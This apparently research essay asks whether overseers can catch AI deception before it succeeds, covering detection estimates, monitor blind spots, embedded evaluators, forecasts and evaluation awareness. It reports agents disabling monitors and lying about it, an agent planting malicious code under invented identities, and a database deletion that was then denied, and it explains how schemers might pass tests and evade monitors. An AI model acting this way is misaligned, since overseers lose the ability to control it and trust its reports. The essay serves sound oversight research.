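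The estimate can be badly wrong even when every deception is detectable in principle. Suppose there are 100 deceptions, half obvious and half subtle, and each of the two searches finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each search then finds 50, with about 41 in common, so the formula gives a total of 61. Together the searches have found 59, so the developer expects to find about two more, when 41 actually remain. The formula is reliable only if the cases found by one search are no easier than average for the other to find, and in this example they are much easier.

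Developers could check the estimate by having people read a random sample of records very thoroughly. If only four of 50 deceptions remain undetected, about 8% of the deceptions in the sample should not have been caught before. If 24 of 70 remain undetected, the share should be about 34%. This would be slow if deception is rare. At 100 deceptions per million records, people would have to read about 200,000 records to find 20 deceptions, and they would still miss any that left no visible trace.

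### Shared blind spots

Searches by similar AI models are especially likely to miss the same cases. Exame (2026) reports that in an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of violations by GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family. The share rose to 51% when GPT-6.2 Astra also read the full reasoning.

If a developer gave its monitor the agents' reasoning and got the same result, the monitor would catch about 40% fewer cases even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Reasoning can still help monitors, since Exame also describes tests in which it revealed problems that weren't apparent from actions alone. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of records. AISI warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots, but measuring that effect here would require running another developer's monitor on the same records.

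OpenAI temporarily made that kind of comparison harder by asking AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. It would be a particular problem for the two-search estimate, because two OpenAI models might find many of the same cases simply by noticing the same things.

Investigators now depend on AI reviewers for most large searches, including Anthropic's scans of its old records. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents to look for harmful actions and acknowledged that this had limitations and biases. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analyses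 were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He and his colleagues still needed the agents because they had too much material to read it all themselves.

Using a model from another developer for the second search would help, but using different evidence would help more. One reviewer could read the transcripts while the other checked only the results, for example by rerunning the tests that an agent claimed had passed. A persuasive transcript couldn't influence the second reviewer. Any deceptions found only by checking results would show what the transcript reviewer was missing.

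### Successes that come to light late

The delay in discovering successful deceptions makes recent detection lags look short, and it also means that the most recent part of any record undercounts successes. Suppose that every month overseers catch five deceptions in progress, while five others succeed and are discovered six months later. The last six months of the record will always show 30 catches and no successes, the same pattern we would see if overseers had a usable window and caught every deception in time.

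Developers can partly correct for this. They first work out from older cases what share of all eventual discoveries people usually make within a month, six months and so on. Then they divide the number of known successes from each period by the share that people should have found by now. Insurers estimate the cost of accidents that customers haven't reported yet in a similar way. With invented numbers, the correction might look like this:

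| How long ago the acts took place | Known successes | Share usually known by then | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 6 months | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| 1 month | 10 | 50% | 20 |

The known successes seem to have halved over the year, but the corrected numbers don't change at all.

The correction works only if people discover new deceptions as quickly as they discovered old ones. If newer models are better at hiding deception, so that people find only 25% of successes within a month, the ten known cases imply 40 in all. If monitors have improved and people find 80% within a month, they imply only about 12. Without knowing which has happened, the developer can't tell a doubling from a substantial fall. Deceptions that nobody ever discovers don't affect the shares, so this method, like the two-search estimate, misses a sufficiently good deceiver.

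The incidents of 2026 are too few to support such a correction, and many of their discovery dates reflect the rush to search old records after July. Future records would be easier to use if developers searched them on a fixed schedule, perhaps one, six and twelve months after the end of each quarter. They would also need to run the original search tool alongside the latest one, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a late discovery was due to the passage of time or to a better tool.

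### What assessors inside a developer could add

All of these methods require records that developers rarely share, and a developer has an interest in reporting a low miss rate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) sets out a proposal from Apollo Research for independent evaluators to work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. Three of these are that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses AI internally, that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment" (roughly, an AI system running inside the company but outside its control), and that the monitors are themselves trusted. The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident properly, but not ways of containing an agent.

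Coverage and capability largely determine q. If monitors cover 90% of internal use and detect 80% of misconduct there, q is 72%. In the October incidents at OpenAI, agents launched software with its monitoring switched off, which is a failure of coverage. Planting test cases in the software that OpenAI was monitoring wouldn't have revealed this gap. The monitors' trustworthiness also matters because developers often build them from their own internal models, which might share the blind spots of the agents they watch or deliberately fail to report misconduct.

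A related post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build more advanced models. Two of them are that its models never attempted to subvert their developers during internal use and that overseers would detect subversive reasoning. In the terms used here, these claims mean that A is zero and q is high. The developer can't use a record with no caught attempts to support the claim about A unless it has separate evidence about q. If there were five independent attempts, overseers would catch none of them about a third of the time with q at 20%, but only about once in 3,000 times with q at 80%.

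Apollo Research has begun to try this at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside the company, examining, among other things, whether models attempt subversion in internal use and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The team will publish two reports. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the team's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect what readers can judge.

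Critics consider the access too narrow. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators access like that of employees. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the outside assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to others. Von Arx values these conversations because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. The restrictions matter most for assessing coverage, since engineers are most likely to know about a system that nobody is monitoring. They matter less for testing the monitor on planted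 cases, provided that the assessors choose the cases.

If assessors repeated their work for each new model, they could publish an estimate of q beside each count of catches. In the false-reports example, they would find that q was 80% in the first half of the year and 40% in the second. The company could then infer from the counts of 160 and 80 that there were 200 attempts in each half, and it would know that its agents had become better at deceiving it. It could learn this before anyone discovered a serious deception that had succeeded, while there might still be time to respond.

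To make the estimates comparable, assessors would need to run the same secret set of planted cases against every model's monitors, plus a new, harder set each time. They would also need to search a sample of the developer's records themselves, with tools the developer hadn't supplied, and report how many cases both they and the developer found. Four months is only slightly longer than the gap between Sol and Astra, so the pilot will probably produce one such estimate, or two at most.

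## Which forecasts, written in advance, would test for a window?

When people don't say beforehand how likely each outcome is, they can explain the result without changing their minds. Suppose a company announces that it caught one of its agents falsifying a log. People who expect clumsy lies to come first will say they predicted this. People who expect capable systems to wait will say that the company caught a careless agent and that the careful ones are still hidden. If the company catches nothing all year, the first group can say that the models are honest, and the second can say that they are still waiting.

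Suppose an optimist had given a catch within a year a probability of 80% and a pessimist had given it 40%. A catch would favour the optimist by two to one, and a year without one would favour the pessimist by three to one (60% against 20%). If they name their probabilities after a catch, both will be tempted to say about 80%, and the catch will favour neither. They could also adjust the definition of a catch or the deadline, so they need to fix those in advance too.

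*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* is an essay on whether AI systems will pretend to share their makers' aims in order to gain power later. For the first AIs that can speed up safety research tenfold, its author lowered the probability of this from about 25% to about 15%. That change implies the new evidence is nearly twice as likely if those systems aren't scheming as if they are. But even careful people reconstruct their earlier beliefs, and the 25% is only what the author "might have guessed" in 2022. Readers could check an update like this more easily if the author had published the 25% in 2022, along with the observations that would lower it and by how much.

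AISI's work on cyberattacks shows that a numerical forecast is easy to check. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. By May two new models had clearly exceeded even that trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single break or a new, faster trend, but either way its February estimate of growth was too low. Few people have made predictions about deception that are as easy to check.

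### Shah's probabilities and Hubinger's doubt

Rohin Shah made some of the most explicit forecasts in his 2020 exchange with Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo suspected that they were talking past each other and suggested putting probabilities on a range of warning shots, from very minor to very major. Shah did so, assuming that progress would come without a sudden jump and that nobody would have solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems able to cause a given level of damage were doing a significant amount of work. Without the second assumption, his numbers would have been somewhat lower, since people might solve the problem early or it might never have existed.

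| Severity of the warning shot | One of Shah's examples | Shah's probability | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | An assistant falsely says it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% | Probably yes |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% | Depends on the reading |
| Major | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from everyone | 60% | No known case |
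| Failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries and fails to release an engineered pandemic | 20% | No known case |

OpenAI's October case fits the 95% level fairly well. A GPT-6 Astra agent told a user that it hadn't removed a monitor when it had, which is about as serious as the lie about the scheduling tool in Shah's example. AI systems also do a significant amount of work now. According to Inc. Russia's report on a letter from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister, the average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day. Shah earns little credit for this result, though, because someone who had said 80% would have done nearly as well.

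The cheating that AISI found in all five models it tested in July is weaker evidence. The Decoder reports that the models, when asked, described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, but AISI says that cheating doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent. These cases look more like a level that Shah left without a probability because it had already happened by 2020. His example was a robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball by moving in front of it.

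The 90% level is harder to grade. A prosecutor might well have been interested if a person had invented identities to get malicious code into a public project, as the Mythos 5 agent did in July. Shah didn't automatically exclude laboratory settings, so he could count this case. But the attempt failed, and it happened in a test with safeguards switched off, whereas his own examples are of AIs in working roles. One of those examples, a system that helps minors find shops selling drugs and alcohol, isn't a deception. The break-ins at real companies have already settled the forecast in Shah's favour if open misconduct counts, but it remains open if only deception in ordinary use counts.

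Nothing known from 2026 reaches the 60% level, but Shah set no end date. His condition depends on when sufficiently dangerous systems are doing "a significant amount of work", and he didn't say who would decide that. A critic could say that the time has passed, and Shah could reply that it is still years away. The 20% forecast for a failed takeover is even harder to test, because people would expect a year without one whether the probability was 20% or 1%.

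Hubinger expected no warning shot for deception, but he gave no probability. He counted only obvious harm from a deployed model, and his example was a model that acts against its makers' aims while actively trying to evade detection. Astra's false denial came during ordinary work, but it harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and OpenAI hasn't established that the agent was trying to evade anything. The Mythos 5 agent did try to evade detection, but in a test. So the 2026 cases don't refute Hubinger's expectation. Someone who sides with Shah may think the definition conveniently excludes these cases, but Hubinger wrote it six years before they happened.

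Even if all four of Shah's probabilities proved accurate, they wouldn't confirm a window, because some of the events he counts as warning shots, such as embezzlement, would be deceptions that had already succeeded.

### What AISI expected in May

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* comes closer to the question, because its subject is how people could lose the ability to catch misconduct. Taylor and colleagues concluded from 25 interviews and the literature that current oversight rests on foundations likely to erode "absent effective intervention". They rated the ways this could happen by severity and likelihood, where "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated.

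The December results showed that Taylor and colleagues were right about the direction of change. Their admission that some properties had weakened faster than they expected is also credible, because it reflects poorly on their foresight.

The size of the error is harder to judge. A 55–75% chance of erosion before a milestone with no date is compatible with erosion in six months or in ten years, so the ratings can't show that erosion came too soon. The milestone also hasn't arrived, since Anthropic has recorded no fully autonomous development of new models, according to Inc. Russia. The number of weakening properties is vague too, given as "many" in the December paper and "several" in the accompanying post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

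The words "absent effective intervention" also make the prediction hard to refute, because if models' reasoning stays readable, AISI can credit the developers who protected it. AISI could avoid this by giving two probabilities that the reasoning will become unreadable, so that one applies whatever developers do. It might say 70% if they carry on as they are and 30% if they stop using a particular training method.

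AISI could also grade its ratings as a set. If it had called ten problems likely and its judgement was sound, roughly five to eight of them should have appeared by the milestone. If all ten had appeared, its ratings would look too low. A single cause, such as more capable models, could produce several of the problems together, which weakens this test.

The questions experts disagree on might be more useful to forecast than the ones they agree on. In May AISI reported that experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden internal states would become dominant, and about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm. If half of them think something is 90% likely and the other half 10%, their average of 50% will look equally reasonable whatever happens. Recording their forecasts separately would show which half understood the problem.

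AISI did recommend more forecasting. Taylor and his colleagues wanted developers' risk assessments to forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". To test for a window this way, a developer whose monitors read the chain of thought would publish the score at which it will stop trusting them and the date by which it expects a model to reach that score.

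### Trends that Astra broke

Researchers had published such a projection for reasoning without written text, and it failed within months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, found that the tasks models can complete this way had doubled in length roughly every year. Length here is the time a person typically takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. The underlying paper, by Gould, Ward and colleagues, used more than 30,000 questions in areas from mathematics to strategic reasoning. PulseAugur's *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities* reports a task length of just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and a projection of 25 minutes by 2030.

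At one doubling a year, the best model should have reached about 4 minutes by September 2026, when Astra appeared. The lowest outside estimate for Astra is 8 minutes, twice that figure, and the most likely range includes the figure projected for 2030.

A developer who had planned around this trend would have expected to have years to find monitors that don't depend on written reasoning, so the miss was serious. It was also useful, because the forecast had a number and a date that let anyone see how wrong it was.

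OpenAI found in March that more training reduced models' control over their reasoning. Astra would have refuted this as a forecast, but marking it wrong would be a little unfair because OpenAI was reporting a pattern it had observed in two families of open models, not making a prediction.

Predictions in words are much harder to grade. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, a fictional model in January 2027 could copy itself onto other servers and evade detection if it escaped and wanted to. FutureSearch judged that Anthropic's Mythos didn't yet have this ability, but found it "easy to imagine" that by January 2027 people would catch a model trying to copy itself or pursue independent goals. The scenario's claim is about ability, so a laboratory test could check it. Catching a model's attempt is closer to what a window requires, but "easy to imagine" could mean 20% or 80%.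 The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, which fits the idea of a window, but the prediction is also hard to grade because it has no probability or date.

### Questions on forecasting sites

Sites such as Metaculus, where people post probabilities, and Manifold, where they bet play money, require users to be more exact. The idea of using them to look for warnings dates back to at least 2023, when *AI safety forecasting questions* included a group called "General Warning Signs". But few of the sites' questions are about deception, and those described here don't test whether failed deception comes before successful deception.

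*AI Warning Signs*, a Manifold copy of a Metaculus question, has the most careful wording. It resolves yes if, before 2030, credible sources report that an AI system scammed someone out of at least $500 without instructions to do anything illegal. The scam must be the AI's own idea and happen outside safety tests. There must also be evidence of apparent intent, such as the model's reasoning or an unmistakable pattern of behaviour. In July 2025 Manifold users gave this a 60% chance. None of the main 2026 cases meets the conditions, since the July deception happened in a test and the October ones cost nobody money.

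A yes would mean that a deception worked and that somebody later found enough evidence to prove it. The answer would be no if banks stopped every scam in time, if scams succeeded but nobody traced them to an AI, or if no AI ever tried one. The site could turn this into a test for a window by adding a question about scams that someone stops before any money is lost, and asking users which kind will come first. Undiscovered scams would still be missing, but users would be forecasting whether a scam is caught before one succeeds.

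Other questions are further from the point:

- *AI honesty #3*, at 48% in April 2025, is about whether researchers will have tools for detecting AI deception by 2027. Its author admits to having no clear definition of deception and would accept one that captures even 40% of what people usually mean. Two fair-minded judges could look at the same tool and disagree.
- Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* stood at 75% in January 2025. It requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a perfectly honest system that failed at a power station could satisfy it.
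- Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, at 66% in May 2025, concerns power-seeking behaviour. It measures a catch, but with no comparison to what people missed, and it may take until 2050 to resolve.

The last of these came from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which interviewed experts to find the questions whose answers would tell us most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. On average, the experts' questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Eight people is a small sample, but the method would work well for choosing forecasts to test for a window. If optimists and pessimists both see a 75% chance that the answer to a question will be yes,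 the answer won't settle anything between them, however many people bet on it.

### How far one record could move the odds

Take an optimist who expects overseers to catch 80% of concealed acts within 30 days, and a pessimist who expects them to catch 30%. A later search of all the records finds eight concealed acts, and overseers had caught six of them in time. If the acts are independent, we can compare how probable each person made this record:

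(0.8⁶ × 0.2²) / (0.3⁶ × 0.7²) ≈ 29

The record favours the optimist by about 29 to 1, so someone who started undecided between the two would now be about 97% sure that the optimist is right.

But the search may also have missed some acts, nearly all of which overseers would have missed too. If it found only half of the uncaught acts, there were four of them instead of two, and overseers actually caught six of ten acts. The odds then fall to about 2.4 to 1, and the undecided person should be only 71% sure.

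| Uncaught acts that the later search missed | True record | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 caught | 29 to 1 for the optimist |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 8 to 1 for the optimist |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 2.4 to 1 for the optimist |
| 3 | 6 of 11 | 1.5 to 1 for the pessimist |
| 6 | 6 of 14 | 63 to 1 for the pessimist |

Each uncaught act divides the optimist's odds by 3.5, while each catch multiplies them by only about 2.7. Three uncaught acts are enough to reverse the result. A developer who wants to persuade a pessimist should therefore put more resources into the later search than into collecting more catches.

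Whether the catches are independent matters just as much. If the six catches were six copies of one agent making the same false report in the same job, they are closer to a single catch. Counting them as one leaves the original search with one caught case and two uncaught, which favours the pessimist's forecast by nearly 5 to 1.

### A forecast that could fail

A forecast that could test for a window would need wording something like this:

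| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | All work by AI agents for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from 1 April to 30 September 2027, including work by unreleased models. Tests that tell or tempt an agent to deceive don't count. |
| Act | An agent disables monitoring, destroys data or falsifies safety research against its instructions, and hides or denies it. Copies that do the same thing in the same job count once. |
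| Monitor | The monitors and human reviewers in place on the day of the act. They catch it if a person confirms the concealment within 30 days and before the agent achieves its aim. |
| Threshold | Overseers caught at least 60% of the acts. |
| Date | Forecasters publish their probabilities by 31 March 2027. The judge searches the records in September 2028 and publishes the result by the end of that year. |
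| Judge | An outside organisation that has full access to the records, uses its own search tools and had no part in running the monitors. |
| Missing data | A second organisation plants known cases to measure what share of uncaught acts the judge's search finds, and the judge scales up the number of uncaught acts to match. The forecast has no result if the search finds less than half of the planted cases, if the corrected total is below ten acts, or if a company can't produce 95% of its records. |

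The population includes unreleased models because, as Inc. Russia reports, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some. The definition of an act excludes honest mistakes because they would far outnumber deceptions in the count, although AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes them among the things monitors should detect.

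With ten acts, the optimist should give this forecast a 97% chance of coming true and the pessimist about 5%, so either answer would be strong evidence. The judge should still publish the full count, because a yes alone can overstate the evidence. In the earlier example, six catches and two known misses become six out of ten after the correction, which only just reaches the threshold. That exact record favours the optimist by only 2.4 to 1, compared with about 20 to 1 if the judge reports only a yes.

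If the search finds no acts of deception, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted, because the search would also find nothing if models deceived without being detected. Optimists may think this harsh, since it gives them no credit if the models did behave well.

A 60% share doesn't show whether a catch or a success came first. For each kind of act with no known case before April 2027, forecasters should therefore also give the probability that overseers catch an attempt before one succeeds. The judge could settle these forecasts from the same records by publishing the date of every act and every catch.

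The developers could search their own records, but they have a stake in the answer. Metaculus could host the question and score the forecasters, but its users can't search a company's logs. AISI, METR and Apollo Research have the necessary skills, but they couldn't search the records without the developers' consent. Apollo's four-month pilot inside OpenAI might be long enough for the final search at that one company, if OpenAI kept its 2027 records. AISI could use its planned voluntary standards on monitoring to ask companies to preserve these records and give a judge access to them. Inc. Russia says AISI expects to publish a draft of the standards within weeks.

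Forecasters would also need information about the models their forecasts cover. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to share evidence of how monitorability changes with a model's design and training. If companies did so before March 2027, optimists and pessimists could base their probabilities on the models that will be in use. Otherwise they would be extrapolating from Astra and its predecessors. The last forecasters who extrapolated from a model's predecessors did not expect it to reach 25 minutes until 2030.

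## Can the window be observed at all?

A forecast about deception needs a judge who can eventually find out what the AI systems did. Sceptics think that nobody could do this for the deceptions that matter most. Their argument has four steps:

1. A completely successful deception is one that nobody ever recognises.
2. If nobody recognises it, no record lists it as a deception, so nobody can date it.
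3. The window ends on the date of the first success (E).
4. So nobody can know when the window will end, or whether it already has.

If this is right, the day before the window closes and the day after look the same to overseers. On both days, they have caught some clumsy lies, fixed the causes as far as they can tell, and seen alerts become rare.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) that when the subject of a test is intelligent, it's hard to tell good behaviour from the appearance of good behaviour. He compared the problem to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who took performance-enhancing drugs and kept winning while professional cycling was cracking down on them. Armstrong hid his drug use so well that he seemed unusually clean.

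But Lance Armstrong's deception worked for years, and people could still date it afterwards. In 2012 he lost the seven Tour de France titles he had won between 1999 and 2005, largely because former teammates testified against him. A successful deception that people discover later still ends a window, so the sceptic's first step describes only some of the successes that matter.

This reply refutes only part of the argument. Some successful deceptions may never be discovered, and if one of them happened before the first known one, the real window was shorter than the record suggests.

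### How much a clean test is worth

How much evidence good behaviour provides depends on how likely a dishonest model is to pass the test, though some sceptics treat it as no evidence at all. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. At the start, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to slip security flaws into its code. The table shows the paper's cases and adds a middle one.

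| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a flaw in 1% of its work, at random | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Puts a flaw in 0.01% of its work, at random | 90% | 47.5% |
| Recognises every test and behaves until it is in use | 100% | 50% |

The tests reveal almost nothing about the assistant in the middle row, even though it can't tell a test from real work. But over 10,000 uses, it has a 63% chance of planting at least one flaw.

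Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* describes both ways of passing behavioral red-teaming, which means searching hard, before release, for inputs that make a model do something very bad. The author wants a procedure that would block 95% of scheming models (those that deliberately work against their developers' safety measures) and only 10% of the others. A clean result would then have to be about 20 times as likely from a non-schemer as from a schemer, and the author thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2. If a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is scheming, a clean result would lower it to 11% with a factor of 2, or to about 1% with a factor of 20.

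Searching harder doesn't solve the problem, because with enough effort testers can probably find inputs that make an honest model misbehave too. Training a model on such tests can also teach it to recognise them. But according to the same essay, red-teaming could produce extremely strong evidence that a model *is* scheming, for instance if it seized a fake chance to escape and took a series of incriminating steps. The weakest schemers might be careless enough to do this. Overseers are therefore much more likely to see a window open than to show that it hasn't yet closed.

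Developers have still relied on clean results. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos Preview model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. The Redwood author was unsure whether current methods alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

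The philosopher John Danaher objected to the stronger claim, that good behaviour is no evidence, in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists believe that people can't expect to understand God's reasons, so suffering that looks pointless is no evidence that it is pointless. Their critics reply that this reasoning undermines many other beliefs, because a God with unknowable reasons might also have reasons to deceive us. Danaher argued that Bostrom's treacherous turn relies on similar reasoning and creates a similar problem. If an AI's good behaviour never counts in its favour, no amount of experience could justify trusting it. He left open whether this shows the reasoning is absurd or gives people another reason to worry.

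Redwood's position mostly avoids this objection because a factor of 2 is still evidence. Five independent clean results, each with a factor of 2, would give a combined factor of 32, which is more than the author asks for. But if a schemer would pass all five tests with the same trick, the combined factor is still only 2. Researchers can investigate whether a schemer would do this, so this version of scepticism could turn out to be wrong, unlike the one Danaher attacked.

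### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a different argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say engineers can test their methods and correct their mistakes only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work on the first try once it is. They don't think evidence from the earlier period carries over, because the AI will then have options that no earlier system had.

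Karnofsky called a similar worry the King Lear problem. Lear learns how two of his daughters will treat a powerless father only after he has given them his kingdom. Such a betrayal could happen without any earlier lie, since a person or an AI may sincerely behave well until power makes other choices attractive. Searching old records for missed deceptions wouldn't help, because there might be none.

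One reply is that researchers can fake the power. In the game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, an AI that can't tell testing from use has to behave the same way in both, so a convincing fake opportunity would show what it would do with a real one. AISI has tried to build settings this convincing with a tool it describes as imitating a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell the resulting records from those of real use.

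A careful schemer could demand more than that. The Redwood essay on red-teaming describes a hypothetical one that acts only after seeing a million tokens of context that look like life at an AI company some months after the AI's release, including new research papers and the results of experiments it ran itself. Faking all this would take a huge amount of work, and testers could hardly be sure they had left no clues. An AI able to take control would probably also be better at spotting fakes than the models researchers had tested them on.

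Some of what developers learn from fake opportunities still carries over to real ones. If a model seizes a fake opportunity, they learn something important about it, and perhaps about its successors. They learn much less if it declines, and the more capable the model, the less they learn.

### Deceptions that come to light

Many deceptions have consequences that are hard to hide. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. A coding agent made by Replit had been working for a customer for about ten days when it deleted the customer's entire production database and then lied about it. The lie was unlikely to last because the data was gone.

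Kovařík and colleagues compare strategic AI to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and switched the car to a cleaner mode until the test ended. The deception was discovered after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. Developers can similarly check what an agent's work does in use, for example whether its code still contains a flaw the agent claimed to have fixed. This works less well when an agent deceives by leaving something undone, such as quietly doing poor safety research.

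Stored records help when the consequences don't surface by themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the January break-in that the company was able to find in August only because it still had the transcripts. Searching records works against a deceptive system only if the developer keeps a copy that the system can't edit.

Hobbhahn thinks the window exists now and is closing. In his view, models have become capable enough to scheme in simple ways, but their reasoning is still mostly readable and they can't yet hide it completely. In 2025 he guessed that this period might last another one to three years, ending between autumn 2026 and autumn 2028. He expected it to end because models would reason without writing their thoughts down, recognise tests more often, and become more skilled.

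This answers part of the sceptic's argument, because Hobbhahn can watch whether the conditions that make deception visible are getting worse without knowing the date of the first perfect deception. Some had worsened by the time GPT-6 Astra appeared, a year later, with far more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had. The early end of his range therefore looks plausible for monitors that depend on readable reasoning. But he was talking mainly about how long researchers will be able to study scheming, and monitors that check actions might catch it for longer.

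### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, could undermine this reply, because researchers measure most of those conditions with tests. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, the rate of scheming rose from 13% to 24% when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from models' reasoning, and fell by a quarter when they inserted such thoughts. Suspicion can also grow without anyone intending it. In one experimental model, it rose from 2% to 20% during reinforcement learning alone.

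Later figures come from several different tests.

| Model and setting | What the model considered or stated | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main behavioural tests | That it might be in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks | That the task might be a test of its alignment | 2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same AISI tasks | That the results of its actions were fabricated | 24% of runs |
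| GPT-6 Astra, the same AISI tasks | That the results of its actions were fabricated | 89% of runs |
| OpenAI's internal use | That it was in a simulation | 0.76% |

The first figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, and the others come from Järviniemi and colleagues. Only the figures for Sol and Astra measure the same thing in the same way. Together with GPT-5.5's figure, which was below 10%, they show a steep trend over three successive models.

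What a model writes is also an incomplete measure of whether it suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but Anthropic also says the model's awareness of being evaluated is "not always verbalized".

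A model may behave better than it would in real use if it thinks someone is testing its conduct, or worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary. Astra often wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues say it might behave differently in a real exercise with access to the real internet.

A model's claim that its surroundings are fake does not excuse everything it does afterwards. Models sometimes write this during real work, as the last row of the table shows. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote it about a real person, and its reasons were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and every one supported carrying on with the task. In about 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers recommend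 that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

When judging the window, underestimating deception is more dangerous than overestimating it. If each generation of models recognises more tests and behaves well in them, the measured rate of deception will fall even if nothing changes in real use. Developers will then believe that they have used the window successfully, even though they can no longer observe it.

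### Why did newer Claude models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about a real example of such a fall. After the July incident, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs. Among the Claude models released after it, Opus 5 tried in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

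Anthropic replayed the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Both organisations found a large difference but explain it differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI found that the newer models were also much more aware that they might be in an alignment test, and says it can't confidently attribute the difference to their training. The two positions are compatible, since training may have contributed even if AISI can't be confident that it did.

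The models' stated reasons slightly support Anthropic's interpretation. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly wrote about practical obstacles, whereas the newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But a model that knew someone was testing its alignment might write the same thing.

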